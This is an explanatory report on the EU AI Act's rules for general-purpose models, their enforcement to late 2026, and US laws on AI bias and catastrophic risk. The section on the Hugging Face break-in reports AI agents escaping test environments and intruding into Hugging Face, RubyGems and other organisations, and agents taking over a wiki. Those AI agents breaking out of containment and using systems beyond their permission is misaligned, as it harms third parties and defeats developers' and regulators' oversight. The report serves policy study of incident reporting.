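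The final text drops the term "foundation model" and regulates general-purpose AI models, which show "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks however the company sells them. Under Article 53, every provider of such a model has four duties:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request
- give firms that build on the model the information they need
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
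- publish a summary of the content used for training

Open-source developers are exempt from the first two obligations unless their model poses a systemic risk. Under Article 54, a company outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

The software firm in the hiring example is better off than in 2021, because it now has a legal right to information about the model, including the type and origin of the training data. The text-model company must record for the authorities what it did to detect bias, but Annex XII, which lists what customers must receive, does not mention these measures. The European Commission (2025) kept this separation in the documentation form of its later code of practice, which marks each item as meant for customers, its own AI Office or national authorities.

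Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The AI Office became part of the Commission, although FLI had wanted an independent agency.

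The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a large effect on the EU market, public health, safety, security, rights or society, and that can spread widely through the products built on them. Recital 110 lists examples, including major accidents, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, discrimination and disinformation. It also includes "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves or train other models.

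Four and a half years earlier, the expert group had removed a footnote about AI systems that build their successors and drift away from human values. Recital 110 contains a shorter version of the same worry. A recital creates no duty by itself, but Article 55 requires providers above the threshold to assess systemic risks, and a court or official deciding what counts as a systemic risk would look to Recital 110. A provider that ignored loss of control would have trouble arguing that it had met this requirement.

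The wording came largely from abroad. The recital refers to "international approaches", and its phrase about control and alignment repeats the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU, the United States, China and other governments had signed at a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. The passage on self-copying models closely follows the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. France, Germany and Italy had proposed that code as the basis for self-regulation, but the recital uses parts of it to explain a binding duty.

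Their resistance did win them a concession in Article 56, which lets a company show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 by following a code of practice. A company that doesn't sign a code still has the same duties, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching them.

### How the computation threshold works

Officials cannot easily tell whether a model is among the most capable in the world, so Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if a company used more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train it.

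For most text models, a simple estimate of the total is

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or parts of words that a model processes. For each token, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

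| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3 × 10^23 | About 3% of the threshold |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Nearly four times the threshold |

A model the size of GPT-3 would have to be trained on about 9.5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, more than 30 times as many as GPT-3 was. The Act counts all computation used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, so the estimate is a minimum.

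Regulators like this measure because it is available early. Companies reserve computers long before they start training, so they know in advance whether they will cross the line. Article 52 gives them two weeks from when they know to notify the Commission, which may be before the model exists. For a safety researcher, this is an improvement on product-safety law, though a developer has these duties only for models that it puts on the EU market.

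The measure is also crude. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with a quarter of the computation, a model that once needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP would need only 5 × 10^24 and fall below the threshold. A small model trained on biological data could be dangerous at a fraction of the threshold. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission move the threshold or designate a model below it, taking account of the model's abilities and how many people and businesses use it. The 2021 proposal had given the Commission no such power over text models. A company whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model is harmless.

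Researchers had cited GPT-3 since 2020 as a reason to regulate general-purpose systems, and FLI had repeatedly pointed to its bias against Muslims. Unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk, the developer of a similar model today would have to document its data, respect copyright and answer its customers' questions, but Article 53 would not require it to reduce the bias. The Parliament's version would have required this, as both communities had asked.

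Neither FLI nor Gebru and her co-authors had proposed a computation threshold. Belfield and colleagues came closest in 2020, when they asked for records of computation. FLI had argued for a single category in July because it was concerned that companies would escape the rules by choosing how to sell a system. A company can't escape the computation threshold that way. The threshold was also high enough to spare most European developers the extra duties at the time, which probably made it easier for France and Germany to accept.

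### ChatGPT, advocates or negotiators

ChatGPT is the most likely reason that duties on general-purpose models were written into the law itself. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) says ChatGPT's rise disrupted the negotiations, and the rapporteurs said they reconsidered because such systems had arrived. The timing also fits. In December 2022 the Council was willing to leave the duties until later and let companies opt out. By the following June, a large majority in the Parliament wanted detailed duties with no opt-out, and the main change in between was that millions of people had used a chatbot.

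But lawmakers already had articles on general-purpose AI to work with before ChatGPT came out, because governments had been drafting them since 2021. In 2022, Voss had proposed covering general systems by default, and Zenner, his adviser, says the Parliament aimed in 2023 for a view of the whole chain from developer to user. If ChatGPT had come out a year later, the Act would probably still have mentioned general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to write the duties afterwards. ChatGPT's popularity also helped the opposing side, because it made Aleph Alpha and Mistral matter to their governments.

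The advocates' contribution is the hardest to measure. The argument that only developers can fix what goes wrong in training appears in FLI's papers, in the brief and in the thinking behind Article 28b, and the rapporteurs had FLI's letter when they made their promise. Some final duties also resemble earlier requests from the catastrophic-risk community, such as the adversarial testing that Avin and Belfield recommended in 2019. By late 2023, however, the G7 code contained similar measures, and drafters could have taken them from there. The demands most clearly FLI's own, compulsory outside assessment and know-your-customer checks, were not adopted, which suggests that the advocates did not decide the outcome.

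The negotiators' role was clearest in November, when three large governments tried to remove binding rules and the Parliament's team walked out. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reported that a tiered compromise seemed to be receding. Open letters could not make the Council accept one, but the Parliament could refuse to agree to the rest of the Act. With elections due in 2024, governments that wanted an AI law soon had a reason to settle.

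## 2024–2026: Which parts of the AI Act took effect

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added in the final months, have applied since August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems, which were the core of the 2021 proposal and contain most of its protections against discrimination, will not apply before December 2027.

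| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material |
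| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

### Why the high-risk requirements are late

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, postponed the last two dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements for hiring and credit software would have applied. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities.

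The lack of standards and the delays in setting up supervision were both real problems. Without the standards, a firm selling hiring software would have had to guess what counted as representative data. Estonia was still preparing its system of supervision in November 2026, and the Commission criticised the delay. ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* reports that the responsible minister, Liisa Pakosta, expected decisions early in the next parliament and would have preferred a single EU authority.

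In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause in both the high-risk requirements and the rules for general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause the month before. The Commission let the model rules take effect in August, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk requirements. One likely reason for the difference is that, for the model rules, a code of practice could stand in for standards, and one office in Brussels supervises the companies instead of national authorities.

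More than 100 civil society organisations and trade unions protested before the Commission published its proposal. They called the wider package, which also loosened data protection rules, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The AI part alone does not support that claim, since it postponed the high-risk duties and left the bans in place, but the delay does more harm than it appears from the dates.

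Since August 2025, a company that makes a text model has had to give information about it to a firm that builds the model into a tool for ranking job applicants. Until December 2027, the Act does not require the firm to do anything with that information, or to examine its data for bias, assess the tool or register it. The fundamental rights impact assessments that campaigners won in 2023 are also on hold, because they belong to the same part of the law.

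High-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply must comply only if their design later changes significantly, so some may never have to. Each month of delay therefore exempts more systems, an outcome Belfield and colleagues warned against in 2020. Vendors update software often, so many hiring tools will probably lose the exemption within a few years. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless.

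Discrimination and data protection law still protect the applicants, but breaches remain hard to prove while nobody has to keep detailed records. The New Indian Express reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the EU also shelved its plans for AI liability rules, which would have made it easier to hold providers responsible for harm. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC had wanted enforceable liability from the expert group in 2019.

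The Omnibus sets fixed new dates that do not depend on the standards being ready, so Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension. Lawmakers could still amend the Act again.

### The bans that already apply

The bans are the part of the rights groups' agenda that took effect on time. Since February 2025 it has been illegal, with limited exceptions, to use AI for social scoring, for harmful manipulation, or for recognising the emotions of workers and pupils. It is also illegal to build face recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

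This goes further than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which required only disclosure for most emotion recognition. But police and border guards may still use the technology. The Act classifies their use as high-risk, and the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027. The lie detectors that rights groups criticized in their January 2021 letter are therefore legal, and for now their makers do not have to document how accurate they are.

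Besides the delay, the Omnibus banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act after such images appeared on the platform, and lawmakers wrote the ban within months. As with COMPAS and *Gender Shades*, the case involved identifiable victims and a named product.

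National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of this ban, and individuals can complain or go to court. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep "nudification" apps off their services. The official guidelines are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply with the ban before the Commission has finalised its interpretation.

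### What the Code of Practice asks for

On 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models began, the Commission published a code of practice to guide them, drafted by independent experts. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of such models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

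A company that signs the third chapter writes down in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests each model, decides whether the results fall within those limits, and sends the AI Office a report before release. According to Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the company also commits to reassess the risks after a serious incident and to add safeguards if those risks are no longer acceptable.

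Every signatory must examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

In this part of the law, the catastrophic-risk community did better than fairness advocates. The expert group had reduced loss of control to a footnote in 2019, but six years later the largest AI companies agreed to test for it. The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks, but it is not one of the four in the final version. Signatories still have to consider threats to fundamental rights when they look for other risks, but they have more freedom to decide that there is nothing to test.

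Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Mistral signed even though its lobbyists had fought binding rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta therefore has to show in some other way that it meets its duties.

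### How the Commission has used its powers

For the first year nobody could enforce these duties, and the Commission relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials about its Mythos model but had not granted access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The EU tested Mythos months later, after American export controls had added to the delay.

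Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to correct a problem. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks. The other covered safety, including how companies protect their models and monitor them after release, and whether outsiders evaluate them. The Commission has not named the companies that received the second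 set.

Lawyers describe the legal force of these requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Companies may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but requests about models fall under Article 91 of the Act and must warn the provider that it can be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Ignoring one would be a considerable risk.

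On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said a formal investigation could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was therefore slightly premature in reporting in October that the EU was "investigating" the two companies.

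Groups concerned with catastrophic risk want the Commission to move faster. Before its enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil society organisations, including SaferAI, urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute has since written that information requests are a necessary first step but are not enough on their own to enforce the Act. The catastrophic-risk community now has people in Brussels who follow each step of enforcement, which it did not have when the Commission was drafting the law.

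### The break-in at Hugging Face

The questions of 6 November concerned incidents that the 2021 drafters had not provided for. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and an unreleased model, with their usual safeguards switched off. Agents running on the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that they were its own (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

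By July, the Article 55 duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" had applied for almost a year, but the power to fine was still about three weeks away. Whether the duty covered a model under test depends on an exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market. The exemption does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that its effect is unclear when a model escapes from a closed test and reaches real systems.

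OpenAI was testing both models when the agents escaped, so it could claim that the exemption relieved it of any duty to report. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Their strongest evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* also argues that a company selling a model in Europe has duties for that model, and that the exemption is for models that nobody sells yet. If both models had been unreleased, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker.

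The Commission goes further. It told Soares that the duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier has said that the Commission can act against a provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act. They say that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development, and that this leaves Europeans "unprotected". No court has ruled on the question.

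OpenAI reported the break-in anyway, and on 23 July the Commission confirmed that it had received a notification and praised the company's cooperation (EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, had both told them before the news became public. Under the Commission's rules, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so OpenAI's notification does not show whether it had to send one.

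The reporting duty is harder to apply to smaller incidents. In May OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, and independent researchers disclosed this in September. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew of the case but had received no formal report. OpenAI said that its agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

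Between May and July, AI agents also used a German wiki for developers as their own noticeboard. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). On 7 September the Commission said that OpenAI had filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the case. The Commission's statement seems the better evidence, and Euractiv may have been repeating its own earlier coverage.

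The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The code also covers serious security breaches. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents does not fit cleanly into either category. Agents that escape a test and do little damage may therefore go unreported, although a safety researcher would want to know about them as much as about those that do serious damage. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason.

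Virkkunen has acknowledged that the AI Office receives reports but has no overall picture, and that it learned of some cases from the press. She thinks companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. The November questions were about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Regnier's argument requires an effect on the EU's market, so whether the Commission can use its powers may depend on the answer to the second question.

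### How far the model rules reach

Providers of the most capable models still assess their own products. Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models but not to use outside experts, although Virkkunen told reporters that the Act does. Signatories to the code commit to outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute wanted an independent assessment before sale, with no such exceptions.

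The Commission can carry out its own evaluation, in particular when a company's answers are insufficient, but it has few people to do so. The AI Office had about 125 staff in October 2026. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Benifei says staffing is nowhere near the level the risks require. The office also has to supervise copyright policies, deepfake labels and the new ban on sexual images, and the largest batch of its first requests concerned training data.

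The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital platforms, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. Most of the providers whose models pose systemic risk are American, so the Commission's first large fine under the AI Act would probably bring the same response.

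The Act only partly covers models that a company keeps for itself. One of its recitals says that the model duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model purely internally, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights in the EU are not affected. A laboratory that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research could argue that it met both conditions. The Commission has said that duties begin with the training run, which suggests wider coverage, but those duties still apply only if the Act covers the model.

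The sanctions have the same weakness. Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, regards restricting a model's sale as one of the Act's strongest tools, but notes that a provider can say it has shut the model down and switched to another. A withdrawal order also has no effect on a model that was never on sale. A fine would still penalize the provider if the Commission could show that the duty applied. Pandit would like regulators to specify what companies must do to prevent further incidents, possibly including cutting a model off from the internet until they have fixed the problem.

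## 2018–2026: The same question in United States law

The United States Congress has never passed a general AI law like the EU's AI Act. Cities, states and presidents have acted separately, and measures against bias have mostly come from different places than measures against catastrophe. American campaigners who failed in one legislature could try another, whereas anyone with a new concern in the EU had to get it into a single proposal. Laws on bias came first in both the EU and the United States, so the American record is a second test of whether they hindered laws on catastrophic risk.

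### The first measures on bias

New York City started with the automated systems its own agencies used to make decisions about residents, appointing a task force in 2018 to recommend how to examine them. The task force reported in November 2019, after members had complained that officials would not tell them which systems the agencies were using. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) call the city's attempts at transparency "longstanding but troubled". In 2026 the city still relied on agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

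In May 2019, San Francisco's elected supervisors banned city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. The ban required no auditor and no measure of fairness, but it left shops and landlords free to use the same software.

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in April 2019. It would have required large companies to check their automated decision systems for bias and inaccuracy, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would have enforced it. Its sponsors have reintroduced it several times, but it has never passed.

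The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022. Its principles included protection from algorithmic discrimination, notice and explanation, and a human alternative to automated decisions. The Blueprint started from people's rights, as Access Now had wanted the EU's law to do, but it was not legally binding.

### How the New York hiring audit works

New York City's council did pass a binding law, *Local Law 144 of 2021*. An employer that uses software to "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The law took effect in July 2023, after the city postponed it twice.

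For software that picks candidates, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its applicants whom the software puts forward. The law covers sex, race and combinations of the two. The auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a supermarket's software considers 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and recommends 400 of the men and 280 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The software would have had to recommend at least 320 women to meet that threshold.

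Under Local Law 144 the supermarket could publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio. A rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

For software that scores candidates, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This is a poor guide to outcomes at an employer that interviews only the top 5%. Women could score above the median at the same rate as men and make up almost none of the top 5%, and the published ratio would still be 1.

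The city had at least chosen a measure, the impact ratio, while the drafters in Brussels left that choice to standards committees. But the ratio only compares how often each group is selected. It doesn't account for who would have done the job well, so it sidesteps the dispute over COMPAS.

### What the audits showed

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found published audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%).

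The researchers do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use the same product, and only one may need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the rules cover its software, and nobody outside can check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an empty web page could mean that the employer has no such software, has misread the law or is ignoring it.

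Employers also had a reason to publish nothing. The fine is between $500 and $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation costs at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.70 would help the person bringing it.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. An industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may be outside the law's scope.

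In 53% of the audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios. The ratios in that study came from 13 reports, about 30 in each, so even if only 4% were too low, there would be roughly one low ratio per report.

The ratios are also less certain than they look, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 200 people applied to the supermarket without stating their sex. If all of them were women and the software rejected every one, the women's selection rate would fall to 280 out of 1,200, and their ratio to 0.58. If the software put all 200 forward, the rate would be 480 out of 1,200, and the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could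 be below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled those with recorded data, the figure fell to 28%.

The law allows auditors to use invented test data when there is too little real data. In at least one audit, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results measured nothing about the software.

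The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the main findings. State auditors called the city's helpline with test questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

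Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that a helpline worker told one test caller to complain to the employer. Their firm sells the bias audits the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, so it would gain from stricter enforcement, but their summary agrees with DLA Piper's. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full. It declined to proactively look for violations, citing limited resources, and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance given how few complaints could reach it.

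### Colorado rewrites its law before it starts

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against algorithmic discrimination. Like the EU's design, it had a category of high-risk systems and placed duties on both developers and the organisations that deploy their products. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers had to assess the impact of their systems every year. According to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act*, Governor Jared Polis soon shared the industry's concern that the law went too far.

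Legislators moved the law's start date from February to June 2026 because they could not agree on changes. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and the US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. The department argued that the disclosure duties compelled companies to speak, and that the duty to prevent discrimination forced them to take race and sex into account. A judge blocked enforcement on 27 April. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) explains that the state and xAI had agreed to the order, so the judge did not rule on these arguments. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement law.

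The new law drops the high-risk category, the duty of care and the annual assessments, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) describes. It covers software that materially influences decisions on education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and government services. A supermarket that uses such software in hiring must tell applicants beforehand. If the software contributes to a rejection, the supermarket must explain the decision and the software's part in it within 30 days. The applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for a review by someone with authority to change the result, though only as far as this is commercially reasonable.

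In one respect this goes further than the EU's 2021 proposal, which gave rejected applicants no role. But the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The loss matters because an explanation of one decision cannot reveal a pattern. An applicant may learn that a low score led to her rejection, but not that the software gives women lower scores in general, and the new law does not require anyone to check whether it does.

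The state can impose fines of up to $20,000 per violation, and individuals cannot sue under the law (National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026)). The law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Colorado adopted the detailed rules in late November 2026, which gave xAI 28 days to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

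### Laws on catastrophic risk

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first American measure on catastrophic risk. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU agreed weeks later, had to report their plans and safety test results to the government. It also directed agencies to act against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing and benefits, and cited the Blueprint as one of the steps it built on. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, together with dozens of other Biden orders.

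In California, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, with the political arm of the Center for AI Safety among its sponsors. Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued over mass casualties or comparable damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

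A year later Newsom signed a lighter bill from Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They don't have to hire auditors or build in a way to shut down their models. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

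| Measure | Concern behind it | Main duty | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City task force, 2018 | Bias | Advise on agencies' software | None | Reported in 2019 |
| San Francisco ban, 2019 | Bias and surveillance | No face recognition by city departments | Lawsuits against the city | In force |
| Algorithmic Accountability bills, from 2019 | Bias | Companies assess automated decisions | FTC | Congress has not passed them |
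| Local Law 144, 2021 | Bias | Yearly hiring audit, notice to candidates | City, mostly after complaints | In force, with few published audits |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Bias and rights | Voluntary principles | None | Never binding |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Both | Report large training runs and tests | Federal agencies | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Bias | Notice, explanation and human review, after the rewrite | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027; court case may delay enforcement |
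| Illinois HB 3773, 2024 | Bias | No discriminatory use of AI in employment | State human rights law | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophic risk | Safety plan, shutdown, audits | Attorney general | Newsom vetoed it |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Publish safety framework, report incidents | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
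| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Publish safety framework, report incidents | Attorney general, up to $3 million for repeat violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Safety rules for developers of the most capable models | State authorities | Signed into law |

### Pressure from Washington

Federal law could override any of the state laws through pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money.

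So far the administration has mainly targeted bias laws. Besides the Colorado suit, the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026 under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power, and no court has ruled on the question, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

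The main bill in Congress threatened state laws on catastrophic risk. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This would rule out further laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both make developers publish a safety framework and report incidents. The bill would not affect state rules for organisations that use AI, so New York City's hiring law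 would be fairly safe.

Trahan has since changed her position, and her outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). This use of AI is close to the scenario the EU's expert group removed from its guidelines in 2019. Democrats will control both houses from January but will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so the bill would need Trump's signature. Obernolte has not endorsed the changes.

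Several state politicians want to divide AI regulation between the federal government and the states. In November the National Governors Association asked Congress to let the federal government handle national and international risks while states govern how AI is used in areas they already oversee (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a similar split at a panel debate in December, though he also wants his own state to require safety protocols from AI companies. He objected to three years of pre-emption because that "is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The tech industry wants one national standard, partly because of the number of state proposals. The industry's trade association CCIA counted 1,134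 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Whether the bias laws got in the way

There is little evidence that laws against AI bias used up legislators' willingness to regulate catastrophic risk. Illinois passed its law on AI in employment two years before SB 315. New York State enacted the RAISE Act although its largest city already had a law on AI in hiring. The federal bias bills never passed, so they can't have used up Congress's willingness to regulate.

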